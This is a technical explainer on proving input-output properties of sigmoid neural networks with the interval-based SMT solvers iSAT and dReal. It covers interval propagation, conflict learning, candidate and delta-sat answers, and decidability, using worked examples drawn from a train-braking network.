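# Verifying sigmoid neural networks with interval-based SMT solvers: how solving time grows with width and depth

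## What the solver is asked to prove

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some region. Testing can miss errors because it runs the network on only finitely many inputs. A proof covers the whole region, which makes verification attractive for networks that advise train drivers or steer aircraft. In *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018) date the first attempts to the early 2000s, mostly in avionics. They name a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who also co-wrote the survey, as the first to do the checking by algorithm. The networks in that early work had tens of activation functions.

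One tool for such proofs is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints has a solution. Sigmoid networks put exponentials into those constraints, and many solvers do not support exponentials. iSAT and dReal, which work by narrowing and splitting intervals, do support them, but their running time grows as a network gains nodes and layers.

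### The network as a system of equations

A fully connected feed-forward network arranges its nodes in layers, and each node receives the outputs of all nodes in the layer before. Write x for the vector of inputs and set h_0 = x. Hidden layer k then computes

z_k = W_k h_(k-1) + b_k, followed by h_k = sig(z_k),

where sig(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) acts on each component of z_k separately. The matrix W_k holds the weights and the vector b_k the biases. Training fixes both, so they enter the solver's problem as constants. The sigmoid rises steadily from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at z = 0. The output layer forms one more weighted sum, with or without a sigmoid after it.

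Width is the number of nodes in a hidden layer, and depth is the number of hidden layers. In *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, Grundt, Jurj and colleagues (2022) trained sixteen networks with three inputs and two outputs, at widths from 12 to 100 and depths from 2 to 5. The largest has 500 sigmoids, and its layer sizes imply 40,500 weights. Doubling its width would double the sigmoids and quadruple the weights between hidden layers, while one more layer of the same width would add 100 sigmoids and 10,000 weights.

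### The property and its negation

An input-output property has a precondition Φ(x), which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition Ψ(y), which describes the acceptable outputs. If F is the function that the network computes, the property is the implication

(y = F(x) and Φ(x)) → Ψ(y), for all x and y.

The networks of Grundt and colleagues produce emergency-braking advice for a train. Their inputs are the train's speed v, the position x_h of its front end and the position x_r of the rear of the train ahead. Output out_0 scores "do not brake" and out_1 scores "brake", and the advice is to brake whenever out_0 ≤ out_1. One property requires the advice to be "brake" whenever 20 < v ≤ 80 metres per second and the gap between the trains is at most the safety distance of 400 metres.

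The implication makes a claim about infinitely many inputs, while a solver searches for a single solution or shows that none exists. Negation turns the claim into a problem of that kind. An implication fails only where its left side is true and its right side false, so a violation of the property is a solution of

y = F(x) and Φ(x) and not Ψ(y).

For the train, the solver checks whether the network equations can hold together with 20 < v ≤ 80, 0 ≤ x_r − x_h ≤ 400 and the forbidden output out_0 > out_1. If the solver returns unsat, no allowed input leads to the forbidden output, so the property holds. If it returns a solution, the solution's values of v, x_h and x_r form a counterexample.

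*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same convention in the field's annual contest, where each specification file defines the counterexamples. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if running the network on the counterexample confirms it. An unsat answer has no comparably easy test, so the reader has to trust the solver.

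### How an SMT solver reaches an answer

An SMT solver combines a search over truth values with a procedure for arithmetic. The standard design replaces each distinct inequality in the formula with a Boolean variable and looks for truth values that satisfy the resulting Boolean formula. The classic search method, DPLL (after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland), first assigns every value that the formula forces. When the formula forces no more values, DPLL picks a variable, tries one truth value, and tries the other if the first leads to a contradiction. A theory solver, which handles only arithmetic, then checks whether the inequalities can all have their assigned truth values at once.

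Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, works through a small case:

x ≥ 10 and (x < 0 or y ≥ 0).

The letters p, q and r stand for the inequalities, in order. The Boolean search may begin with p and q true. The theory solver rejects this pair because no number is at least 10 and below 0. The solver then adds the clause "not p or not q", which keeps the search from trying the pair again. The search next tries p and r true and q false, and x = 10, y = 0 satisfies the formula.

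A solver returns sat, usually with a solution, or unsat. It may also return unknown if its methods cannot establish either answer. Solvers for nonlinear arithmetic can also give intermediate answers. iSAT can return a candidate solution, which is a small box that it could not rule out, and dReal can return delta-sat, which guarantees a solution only up to a tolerance. Both kinds of answer must be checked before they can be treated as counterexamples.

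Writing down the query takes little computation compared with the solver's search. Albarghouthi shows that the formula for a piecewise-linear network grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and connections, and a sigmoid network's formula is just as compact with one equation per sigmoid.

### Why ReLU networks split into linear cases

Most of the verification literature that Leofante and colleagues surveyed concerns another activation function, the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A solver can represent it exactly with two implications: if z > 0 then h = z, and if z ≤ 0 then h = 0. Once the search has picked a case for every node, only linear constraints remain, and these are solvable in polynomial time. A network with N ReLU nodes therefore yields at most 2^N linear problems. With a few hundred nodes, that is far too many to enumerate, but the number is finite, and many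 cases can be ruled out early. For example, if the precondition keeps a node's z positive, then h = z and the node needs no case distinction.

No part of the sigmoid's graph is straight, so a finite set of linear constraints can enclose it but not reproduce it exactly. Albarghouthi cuts the input axis at −1, 0 and 1 and allows the output to take any value in a box over each piece. For inputs between 0 and 1, the box runs from 0.5 to 0.73. More cuts make the boxes tighter but give the Boolean search more cases. If the boxes contain the whole curve, any property proved with them also holds for the real network. A solution the solver finds may still be impossible in the real network, because it can use a point inside a box but off the curve.

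### Calculating with intervals

iSAT and dReal can keep the exponential function in the constraints and reason about ranges of values. The basic operation is interval arithmetic. To add two intervals, one adds their lower ends and their upper ends:

[−1, 0.5] + [0, 1.5] = [−1, 2].

Multiplication by a positive weight scales both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. The sigmoid is easy to handle because it always increases, so its smallest and largest values on an interval lie at the ends:

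sig([−1, 2]) = [sig(−1), sig(2)] = [0.26894…, 0.88079…].

A computer has to round these decimals, and the direction matters. Rounding to the nearest third decimal would raise the lower end to 0.269, which is larger than sig(−1), so the interval would no longer contain a value that the node can take. If the only violation of the property used that value, the solver would discard it and return unsat for a false property. Solvers therefore round lower ends down and upper ends up, which gives [0.268, 0.881]. Grundt and colleagues do this in iSAT by using the neighbouring floating-point number. The bound of 0.73 in Albarghouthi's box is slightly below sig(1) = 0.7311, which is harmless in a textbook illustration but would make a solver unsound.

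Outward rounding accounts for rounding errors in the solver's calculation but not in the network's. The query describes a function on real numbers, whereas the deployed network runs in floating-point or other machine arithmetic. Albarghouthi cites Jia and Rinard (2020), who show that a network verified in real arithmetic may not be robust at the level of bits.

Even with perfect rounding, the intervals can be too wide because interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. If x lies in [0, 1], then x + (−x) is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. Such overly wide intervals are normal in a fully connected network, where all nodes in a layer depend on the same inputs. If a wide output interval overlaps the forbidden outputs, it doesn't show whether the network can produce them, so the solver has to split intervals and calculate again on the parts.

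### What kind of guarantee, and over which inputs

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample. Many incomplete verifiers calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain all reachable outputs. If that region contains no forbidden outputs, they have a proof. Otherwise, the question stays open. Whether a verifier is complete can depend on the activation function. In the report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of one entrant, PyRAT, describe its output bounds as sound in general but claim completeness only for ReLU networks.

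Albarghouthi notes that constraint-based methods, which include SMT solvers, are also called complete verification in the literature. The label fits networks that linear constraints can express exactly, but it doesn't fit iSAT on sigmoid networks because, as Grundt and colleagues point out, iSAT often ends with only a candidate solution. An unsat result from iSAT is still a proof. A candidate solution needs further checking, such as running the network on points from the box, and if none of them violates the property, the question remains open.

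A proof's value also depends on the region it covers. Local robustness concerns only inputs close to one known input. Grundt and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network had to keep recognising the same digit. Robustness is violated if any of the nine other digits scores at least as high as the correct one. The team checked each of the nine with a separate query, which made 180 queries for 20 images. Nine unsat answers prove robustness around one image only.

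The braking property covers all speeds in a span of 60 metres per second, combined with all gaps up to 400 metres. It is not global in the sense of Leofante and colleagues, who use that word only for properties over the whole input domain, but a single proof covers every situation in the range. Neither task is easier by definition, because the train query has only three inputs but they vary widely, while the digit query has 784 inputs that hardly change but whose small changes can add up in the weighted sums of the first layer.

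### How to read a solving time

Kaulen and colleagues define a benchmark instance as a property, a network and a time limit, and a solving time is hard to interpret without all three. The property includes the input region, whose size matters because the same network can be quick to verify on a small box and infeasible to verify on a large one. Solving time also depends on the answer, since the solver can stop at the first counterexample it finds but must rule out counterexamples across the entire region to prove the property.

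Solving time also depends on the machine. The 2025 competition ran all tools on rented cloud machines of equal cost, and its organisers measured each tool's start-up time on tiny networks to correct for it. Results from separate papers are rarely this comparable, so a factor of two between them is weak evidence about the solvers. Time limits vary even more. The competition capped the combined time limits of all instances in a benchmark at six hours, enough for a hundred instances of 3.6 minutes each, while Grundt and colleagues allowed four hours for each run. The same query can therefore count as a failure under the shorter limit and a success under the longer one.

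A timeout gives only a lower bound on the time needed, and averages tend to hide this. In one comparison by Grundt and colleagues, iSAT finished 36 of 64 runs on the braking networks and reached the four-hour limit on the other 28. Counting each timeout as four hours, the runs took about 4.87 days (117 hours) in total, or 1.83 hours each on average. The timeouts account for 112 of those hours, while the 36 finished runs took only about eight minutes each. The mean therefore mostly reflects the chosen limit and the number of timeouts.

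Leaving out timeouts creates the opposite error. If larger networks time out more often, the average solving time includes only their easiest queries and can even fall as the networks grow. The share of queries that time out at each network size is usually a safer measure of the effect of width and depth.

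## How iSAT searches

During a four-hour run, iSAT repeats two steps. It splits the range of one variable in two and keeps one part, then works out which values of the other variables this choice rules out. Fränzle, Herde and colleagues (2007) presented the algorithm in *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* as a departure from the standard design, which has a separate theory solver. In iSAT, the Boolean search controls the arithmetic directly. Splitting the range of a real variable is then the same kind of step as choosing a truth value, and the techniques that made Boolean solvers fast, such as learning from dead ends, also work for real variables.

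### Simple bounds and primitive constraints

iSAT can narrow intervals only for a fixed list of operations, so it first takes the formula apart. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the resulting pieces for iSAT3, the version they used on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. A simple bound limits one variable from one side, for example x < 1 or x ≤ 1. A primitive constraint contains a single operation, for example h = x + y or h = sin x. Anything longer needs auxiliary variables, which name the intermediate results. The neuron h = sig(4x − 2) becomes

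a = 4x, b = a − 2, h = sig(b).

The last piece works only if the solver has a built-in sigmoid operation. Otherwise, an exponential, a sum and a product replace it. A requirement such as y ≥ 1.2 is already a simple bound, so it needs no rewriting.

A weighted sum needs about one multiplication and one addition per weight. The largest braking network of Grundt and colleagues has 40,500 weights, so it becomes roughly 81,000 primitive constraints plus 500 sigmoids. Nearly all of these add their own auxiliary variable.

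### Decisions and propagation

Every variable starts with a finite range, and together these ranges form a box with one dimension per variable. In a decision, iSAT splits one variable's interval, for instance at the midpoint, and sets one part aside for later. *iSAT3 Manual* (Scheibler, 2016) illustrates the next step with the constraint x · y = 8, where x and y both lie in [2, 4]. Suppose the solver keeps the part with x ≥ 3. Any y above 8/3 would now make the product larger than 8, so the solver lowers the upper limit of y to 8/3. The box is now [3, 4] for x and [2, 8/3] for y. Nothing more follows from the constraint, so the solver makes another decision.

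This kind of narrowing is called interval constraint propagation (ICP), and the routine that does it for one kind of constraint is called a propagator or contractor. A propagator can narrow the interval of any variable in a constraint using the intervals of the others. For the constraint h = x + y, Scheibler and colleagues start with h in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10]. Forward propagation adds the intervals of x and y, which gives [5, 13], and keeps the overlap with the old interval of h, which is [5, 9]. Backward propagation rearranges the equation to y = h − x, which gives [5, 9] − [1, 3] = [2, 8], so the interval of y shrinks from [4, 10] to [4, 8]. The same calculation for x leaves its interval unchanged.

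The solver can also propagate bounds through the sigmoid in both directions. Going backward, it uses the inverse function ln(h/(1 − h)). For example, if the sigmoid's output h is at least 0.319, the weighted sum inside it is at least about −0.76. Across a whole network, forward propagation carries the allowed inputs towards the outputs, and backward propagation carries the forbidden outputs towards the inputs. Scheibler and colleagues found the backward direction especially hard, which they attributed to the nested exponentials.

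The solver keeps a queue of variables whose intervals have changed. For each variable in the queue, it revisits every primitive constraint that contains that variable. Propagation ends when the queue is empty. Similarly, in the Boolean part of the formula, if all but one of the alternatives joined by "or" are false, the solver infers that the last one is true.

The braking query contains no "or", so every constraint must hold from the start and iSAT has no truth values to choose. Almost all its work is splitting and narrowing intervals. Its ability to handle complicated Boolean structure is of little use on a query like this.

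### Learning from conflicts

When propagation leaves a variable with an empty interval, the current box contains no solution. This is called a conflict. Before undoing any decisions, the solver looks for the cause. It has recorded, for each bound it deduced, the earlier bounds that led to it, and these records form an implication graph. The solver follows the graph backwards from the conflict to find a set of bounds that cannot all hold together, then adds a clause that forbids the combination.

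Suppose we extend Scheibler's example with a variable t = x + y, an unrelated variable w, and a Boolean variable p that implies t ≥ 6.5. The solver decides x ≥ 3 and deduces y ≤ 8/3 as before. It then halves the range of w and sets p to true, which gives t ≥ 6.5. Since y is at most 8/3, x must be at least 3.83. Since x is at most 4, y must also be at least 2.5. The product then limits x to at most 8/2.5 = 3.2, which contradicts x ≥ 3.83.

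The implication graph traces the conflict back to x ≥ 3 and p, but not to the range of w. The solver therefore adds the clause "x < 3 or not p" and undoes the decisions on p and w in one jump. The decision x ≥ 3 still stands, so the new clause immediately forces p to be false. Without the graph, the solver would have tried the other half of w's range and run into the same conflict.

For a neural network, the learned clauses combine bounds on inputs and node values, and a clause learned in one part of the box can shorten the search in another. Scheibler explains that iSAT3 can also carry clauses over from one query to the next if the queries share constraints. This would suit the robustness checks on digit images, where the nine queries per image share the same network and input region, but the manual gives no timings for it.

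Once the solver has refuted both parts of every split it has made, nothing remains to search, and it returns unsat.

### Two neurons by hand

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show how propagation makes up for wide intervals, and how slowly it can do so. Let x lie in [0, 1] and let

h1 = sig(4x − 2), h2 = sig(2 − 4x), y = h1 + h2.

The two weighted sums are always negatives of each other. Since sig(−z) = 1 − sig(z), the output y is 1 for every x.

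Interval arithmetic does not find this. Both weighted sums range over [−2, 2], so both neurons range over [0.119, 0.881], and y gets the interval [0.238, 1.762]. (All decimals in this example are computed from unrounded values, then rounded down for lower ends and up for upper ends.) y could reach the upper end only if both neurons were at 0.881 for the same x, but h1 reaches that value only at x = 1 and h2 only at x = 0.

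Suppose the property to prove is y < 1.2. The query then contains its negation, y ≥ 1.2, which backward propagation uses to tighten the bounds on h1 and h2. Since h2 is at most 0.881, h1 must be at least 1.2 − 0.881 = 0.319, and by the same reasoning h2 must also be at least 0.319. Applying the inverse sigmoid to these bounds gives 4x − 2 ≥ −0.758 and 2 − 4x ≥ −0.758, so x must lie in [0.310, 0.690].

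With this smaller interval for x, a new forward pass puts both neurons in [0.319, 0.681] and gives y ≤ 1.362. This still allows y ≥ 1.2, but the backward pass now requires each neuron to be at least 1.2 − 0.681 = 0.519. h1 can reach 0.519 only if x > 0.5, and h2 only if x < 0.5. The interval for x is therefore empty, and the solver has proved the property in two rounds without splitting.

Proving y < 1.05 takes more work. The table shows the rounds for the query y ≥ 1.05 if each pass updates both neurons from the same bounds.

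| Round | Interval of x at the start | Upper limit of h1 and h2 | Upper limit of y | New lower limit of h1 and h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 1] | 0.881 | 1.762 | 0.169 |
| 2 | [0.102, 0.898] | 0.831 | 1.662 | 0.219 |
| 3 | [0.182, 0.818] | 0.781 | 1.562 | 0.269 |
| 4 | [0.250, 0.750] | 0.731 | 1.462 | 0.319 |
| 5 | [0.310, 0.690] | 0.681 | 1.362 | 0.369 |
| 6 | [0.366, 0.634] | 0.631 | 1.262 | 0.419 |
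| 7 | [0.418, 0.582] | 0.581 | 1.162 | 0.469 |
| 8 | [0.469, 0.531] | 0.531 | 1.062 | 0.519 |

In round 8 the lower limit passes 0.5 for both neurons, which again requires x to be on both sides of 0.5.

Each round tightens the limits by exactly 0.05. If U is the current upper limit of both neurons, the backward pass raises the lower limit of h1 to 1.05 − U, which raises the lower limit of x. Because h2 = 1 − h1 at every x, the next forward pass then lowers the upper limit of h2 to 1 − (1.05 − U) = U − 0.05. For a threshold c above 1, each round tightens the limits by c − 1, and the number of rounds is 0.381/(c − 1), rounded up. A threshold of 1.01 would take 39 rounds. The network is the same in all three cases, so the extra work comes entirely from how close the property is to being false.

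### When propagation has to stop

Some propagation sequences never end. One example is the pair of constraints y = x and y = x/2 with x in [0, 1]. The second constraint limits y to at most 0.5, the first then limits x to at most 0.5, the second then limits y to at most 0.25, and so on. The only solution is x = 0, but in exact arithmetic no finite number of halvings reaches it. With double-precision numbers, propagation would continue for over a thousand halvings.

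iSAT therefore has two thresholds, and in iSAT3 the user can set both. The minimum progress δ applies to propagation. If a newly deduced bound improves on the current one by δ or less, the solver discards it, unless the new bound produces a conflict. With δ = 0.01, the halving sequence stops at x ≤ 1/64, because the next step would gain less than 0.01. The minimum splitting width ε applies to decisions: the solver splits only variables whose intervals are wider than ε. Without it, the solver could cut a box around a solution into ever smaller boxes and never finish.

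The two-neuron example shows how these rules can affect an answer. The query is again y ≥ 1.05, now with δ = 0.06 and ε = 0.1. To keep the calculation short, the example treats each neuron as a single step and omits the auxiliary variables for the weighted sums, which iSAT would also narrow and could also split.

The first backward pass would raise the lower bound of both neurons from 0.119 to 0.169. The gain of 0.05 is too small, so the solver discards both new bounds and x stays in [0, 1]. Propagation stops after half a round, so the solver has to split. We assume that it always splits x at the midpoint and tries the lower half first.

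With x in [0, 0.5], h1 is at most 0.5 and y at most 1.381. The next two splits lower the upper bound on y to 1.150 for x in [0, 0.25] and to 1.064 for x in [0, 0.125]. After every split, the backward pass again yields a bound 0.05 tighter on each neuron, and the solver again discards it.

The fourth split leaves x in [0, 0.0625]. A forward pass could now lower the upper limit of h1 from 0.183 to 0.149. This would bring y down to about 1.03, below the required 1.05, and refute the box. But the improvement on h1 is only about 0.034, so the solver discards that bound before it gets as far as y. All remaining intervals are narrower than 0.1, which rules out further splits. With no conflict and no move left, the solver stops and returns this box as a candidate solution:

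x in [0, 0.0625], h1 in [0.119, 0.183], h2 in [0.817, 0.881], y in [1.05, 1.064].

The box contains no solution, since y is always 1. With δ = 0.01, the solver would have kept every gain in the table and proved the property in eight rounds.

Scheibler and colleagues considered lowering δ because discarding bounds led to coarse intervals, later conflicts and additional decisions. They warn, however, that iSAT3 would then have to store millions of new bounds, which would also enlarge the implication graph. The best setting therefore depends on the query, and published solving times depend partly on the thresholds used.

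### What the three answers mean

Neither threshold can make an unsat answer wrong. A discarded bound leaves the box larger than necessary, so the solver may search values it could have excluded, but it never excludes a value that might be part of a solution. Scheibler therefore describes an UNSATISFIABLE answer as certain as long as the program has no bugs.

SATISFIABLE is also a definite answer. Scheibler's first example asks for whole numbers from 1 to 100 with a² + b² = c², and iSAT3 returns a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5. If iSAT3 reports SATISFIABLE with wider intervals, all values in them are solutions. iSAT3 cannot always give a definite answer, and in 2016 its developers were still working on ways to confirm solutions in more cases.

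The third answer, CANDIDATE SOLUTION, guarantees much less. Each primitive constraint has a solution somewhere in the box, but there may be no single point that satisfies them all. In the box above, h1 = 0.18 and h2 = 0.88 add up to 1.06, which satisfies the sum and the requirement on y, but the first neuron produces 0.18 only at an x of about 0.12, outside the box. Both neuron constraints have a solution in the box at x = 0, where h1 is 0.119 and h2 is 0.881, but those values add up to 1, which doesn't meet the requirement on y.

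The manual says that most candidate boxes have a solution inside or nearby, but it gives no figures. In case of doubt, it recommends running the solver again with smaller thresholds. For a safety property, a nearby solution can also be misleading. In the two-neuron example, a slightly weaker requirement, y ≥ 1, has solutions throughout the box, yet the property being checked holds for every input.

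### Repeated work in the queue

The solver can reach the same bounds by a short or a long route, depending on the order in which it takes variables from the queue. Scheibler and colleagues illustrate this with two constraints of the following form:

C1: r = x + s, and C2: s = x².

Suppose x lies in [0, 2], so that s lies in [0, 4] and r in [0, 6]. A decision then lowers the upper limit of x to 1. If the solver evaluates C1 first, it still uses the old limit of s and gets r ≤ 1 + 4 = 5. It then evaluates C2 and gets s ≤ 1. Because s has changed, it has to evaluate C1 again, which gives r ≤ 2. If it had started with C2, it would have needed only one calculation for r. In a larger formula, the intermediate limit of 5 would also have triggered calculations in every other constraint that contains r, and the solver would have to redo those.

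Scheibler and colleagues conclude that sorting the constraints from inputs to outputs is not enough, because the solver mixes forward propagation with backward propagation, which needs the opposite order. Their formulas for the cart and its network contained hundreds of constraints with this structure. They gave iSAT3 special routines that calculate the network and the motion of the cart as whole functions. This keeps the intermediate results out of the queue and makes the solver much faster on these problems.

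A better update order does not always help. In the two-neuron example with y ≥ 1.05, the solver could update one neuron at a time and immediately pass each gain on to the other. It would then need 15 single updates, whether it alternated between the neurons or worked on one throughout, compared with 16 in the table's eight rounds. The constraints themselves slow progress here, because each pass through the sum recovers only 0.05 of what interval arithmetic lost.

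### HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3

Three programs implement the algorithm, and studies of neural networks have used all three. The first, HySAT, shares its name with an earlier solver and will receive only bug fixes now that it has a successor, according to its University of Oldenburg page. Grundt and colleagues say that NeVer, an early tool for verifying sigmoid networks, used HySAT. They themselves used its successor, iSAT. Scheibler and colleagues used iSAT3 for the cart, which the University of Freiburg lists as the successor to iSAT.

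HySAT, iSAT and iSAT3 all combine Boolean search and interval propagation as described above, and they read the same input format. HySAT and iSAT work on bounds directly, and each of their decisions splits an interval. iSAT3 instead represents every bound by a literal, a true-or-false item that a Boolean solver can handle. It first decides existing literals, which may include bounds from earlier steps of the search, and splits an interval only when none are left. It also simplifies formulas more thoroughly before the search begins. A time measured with iSAT3 is therefore only a rough guide to how long iSAT would take on the same network, even on the same machine.

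iSAT3 has found its main practical use outside neural networks. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2021) report that a commercial product uses it to find unreachable code in embedded software, for example in cars. Since version 0.03 it can also reproduce the rounding of ordinary computer arithmetic exactly. This would address the gap between a network on real numbers and the deployed network, but the operations that Scheibler lists for this mode include no exponential function, so a sigmoid cannot be written in it directly.

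## How dReal searches, and what its tolerance means

iSAT sometimes ends with a candidate solution, which leaves open whether the property holds. Nobody knows whether a solver could avoid such endings on every sigmoid network, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem in logic. dReal's developers worked around the problem by asking an easier question, in which every constraint may miss its target by a small tolerance called delta. (It is unrelated to iSAT's minimum progress δ.) A solver can always answer the easier question in finite time, but one of the two possible answers no longer settles whether the property holds.

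### Whether exact verification is possible at all

A class of problems is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and comparisons, which are enough to describe ReLU networks. Adding the sine function makes the statements undecidable. Whether they stay decidable when the exponential function is added instead has been an open question since the 1950s, known as Tarski's exponential function problem.

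Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verifying neural networks whose nodes may use sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or NLReLU is decidable if and only if the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation is decidable. NLReLU is a less common function defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1).

One direction is short. The equation h = sig(z) means the same as (exp(z) + 1) · h = exp(z), so an algorithm for exponentials could also verify networks. For the other direction, Isac and colleagues have to express multiplication and a restricted form of the exponential using only activation functions and weighted sums. The key is a formula for the logarithm of a number x between 0 and 1:

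ln x = sig⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

The three terms on the right equal ln x − ln(1 − x), ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x) and ln(1 + x), so everything except ln x cancels. Logarithms then turn multiplication into addition.

Because the formula needs NLReLU, the theorem doesn't establish the equivalence for networks that use only sigmoids. Verifying those networks is decidable if Tarski's problem has a positive answer, and could be decidable even if the answer is negative. Ivanov and colleagues had already shown in *Verisig* (2018) that it is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. For networks with a single hidden layer, they proved decidability without the conjecture, under mild assumptions on the weights. All sixteen braking networks of Grundt and colleagues have at least two hidden layers, so the single-layer result does not cover them.

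An open decidability question does not make any particular query hard. Interval solvers have difficulty mainly with borderline queries, such as y > 1 for the two-neuron network whose output is always exactly 1. This query has no solution, but the number of propagation rounds needed to prove y < c grows without limit as c approaches 1 from above.

### Relaxing the constraints by delta

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, remove the need to settle borderline cases. They first rewrite every constraint so that its right side is zero. The delta-weakening of the formula then replaces each equation f = 0 by |f| ≤ delta. For inequalities, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, use a more direct form, in which f ≥ 0 becomes f ≥ −delta. A delta-complete solver always returns one of two answers:

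- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
- delta-sat: the weakened formula has a solution.

Only unsat is an exact answer about the original formula. Delta-sat means that the weakened formula has a solution. Every solution of the original formula also solves the weakened one, but the weakened formula can have a solution when the original has none. In that case, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

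This overlap makes the problem decidable, provided that every variable has a bounded range. For constraints that must all hold, the proof covers the box of possible values with a grid fine enough that each constraint function f differs by less than delta/4 between any point and a nearby grid point. The algorithm evaluates each f at each grid point with an error below delta/8 and accepts the point if all results are smaller than delta/2 in absolute value. At an accepted point, the true absolute values are below 5/8 delta, so the weakened formula holds. If the algorithm accepts no point, then every grid point has some f with an absolute value of at least 3/8 delta. The absolute value of that f stays above 1/8 delta at all points near that grid point, so the original formula has no solution in the box.

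The grid is useful for the proof, but it would have too many points to check in practice. With 1,000 values per variable, it would have a billion points for a formula with three variables and 10^60 for one with 20.

Gao and colleagues also show that the delta-decision problem is NP-complete for bounded formulas with addition, multiplication, exp and sin. Boolean satisfiability and the exact verification of ReLU networks are also NP-complete, and the known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. In lecture slides on dReal, Zufferey (2016) concludes optimistically that nonlinear theories over the reals are "just polynomially harder than SAT".

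For networks, the conclusion depends on how one writes the formula. The proof assumes a limit on how deeply functions are nested, since evaluating a nested expression can take time exponential in its depth. A network written as one expression has one level of nested sigmoids per hidden layer. Giving each node its own variable and equation keeps the depth constant, but it adds variables to the search and changes what delta means.

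### What each answer says about a network

An unsat answer proves the property for all allowed inputs, with no tolerance involved. The dReal website states this guarantee. As with iSAT, the guarantee covers the network on real numbers, not the deployed one.

To see what can happen with delta-sat, take the two-neuron network again and the property y < 1.00001. Written as a single constraint, the query is

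sig(4x − 2) + sig(2 − 4x) − 1.00001 ≥ 0, with x in [0, 1].

The left side equals −0.00001 for every x, so the query has no solution and the property holds. At dReal's default delta of 0.001, the weakened query only requires the left side to be at least −0.001, which is true for every x. dReal may therefore return delta-sat even though the property holds. If the user lowers delta to 0.000001, the weakened query has no solution either, so unsat is the only correct result.

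To prove theorems, Gao and colleagues recommend trying again with a smaller delta after a delta-sat answer. If a property holds with some margin, a small enough delta produces an unsat answer, although the run may take too long to finish. No delta produces an unsat answer for the borderline query y > 1, because the weakened query y > 1 − delta always has solutions. If the property is false, every run returns delta-sat, so the user has to check the returned box for a real counterexample, as with iSAT's candidate solutions.

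In the single-constraint query, delta is a tolerance on the output. This changes if each node has its own equation. Suppose the query consists of

h1 = sig(4x − 2), h2 = sig(2 − 4x), y = h1 + h2 and y ≥ 1.003.

With delta at 0.001, each of the three equations may be off by 0.001, so y can reach 1.003 in the weakened query, while the requirement drops to y ≥ 1.002. dReal may therefore return delta-sat even though the property holds with a margin of three times delta.

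In larger networks, the gap can be much wider. If a node adds up the outputs of 100 hidden nodes with weights of 1 or −1, and each output may be off by 0.001, the sum can be off by 0.1. The sigmoid shrinks this error because its slope is never more than 1/4, but large weights in the next layer can amplify it again. The output margin that guarantees an unsat answer at a given delta therefore depends on the network's width, depth and weights. With delta set to 0.001, the margin may need to be many times larger than delta.

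Gao and colleagues argue that a delta-sat answer is useful in its own right, because if a small perturbation would make a system unsafe, "it can hardly be regarded as safe in practice". This is convincing when delta is about as large as the disturbances the system will face, but for a neural network delta is often much larger. A single rounding in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic changes a number near 1 by less than a ten-millionth, and the default delta is 10,000 times larger. A delta-sat answer at the default setting is therefore weak evidence that the deployed network could violate the property.

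### Branch and prune

dReal follows the standard design, in which a Boolean solver chooses the constraints and a separate theory solver handles the arithmetic. On the braking query, which contains no "or", the theory solver does nearly all the work.

Gao and colleagues describe its search as a loop over a stack of boxes, which at first contains only the box of all allowed values:

1. Take a box from the stack. If the stack is empty, return unsat.
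2. Narrow the box with one constraint after another until none of them narrows it further. If the box becomes empty, go back to step 1.
3. If any side of the box is at least as long as the stopping width, cut the box in two along that side, put both parts on the stack and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, return delta-sat with this box.

The stopping width must be small enough that no constraint function changes by delta or more within a box of that size. Every point in the returned box then satisfies the weakened formula.

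This guarantee also depends on the routine that narrows the boxes. The routine must never enlarge a box or remove a solution, and it must not return a box that interval arithmetic alone could rule out. Gao and colleagues prove that the search is delta-complete exactly when the routine meets all three conditions. In their example, a faulty routine narrows x from [−1, 1] to the single point 1 for the constraint x² + 1 = 0, so the solver would report delta-sat at a point where the left side is 2.

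The current version, dReal4, uses a different stopping test. According to the dReal programming reference, the search ends when each constraint either holds throughout the box or has a range of values at most delta wide. Otherwise, dReal4 splits the widest interval among the variables in the constraints that fail the test. A variable that hardly affects the constraints can therefore keep a wide interval.

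A sample run on the dReal project page fits this rule. With delta at 0.001, dReal returns a box for the constraint sin(x) + cos(y) = z that is about 0.00035 wide in x, 0.00069 in y and 0.00044 in z. Across this box, sin(x) varies by about 0.00011 and cos(y) by about 0.00033, so sin(x) + cos(y) − z varies by about 0.0009, just under delta.

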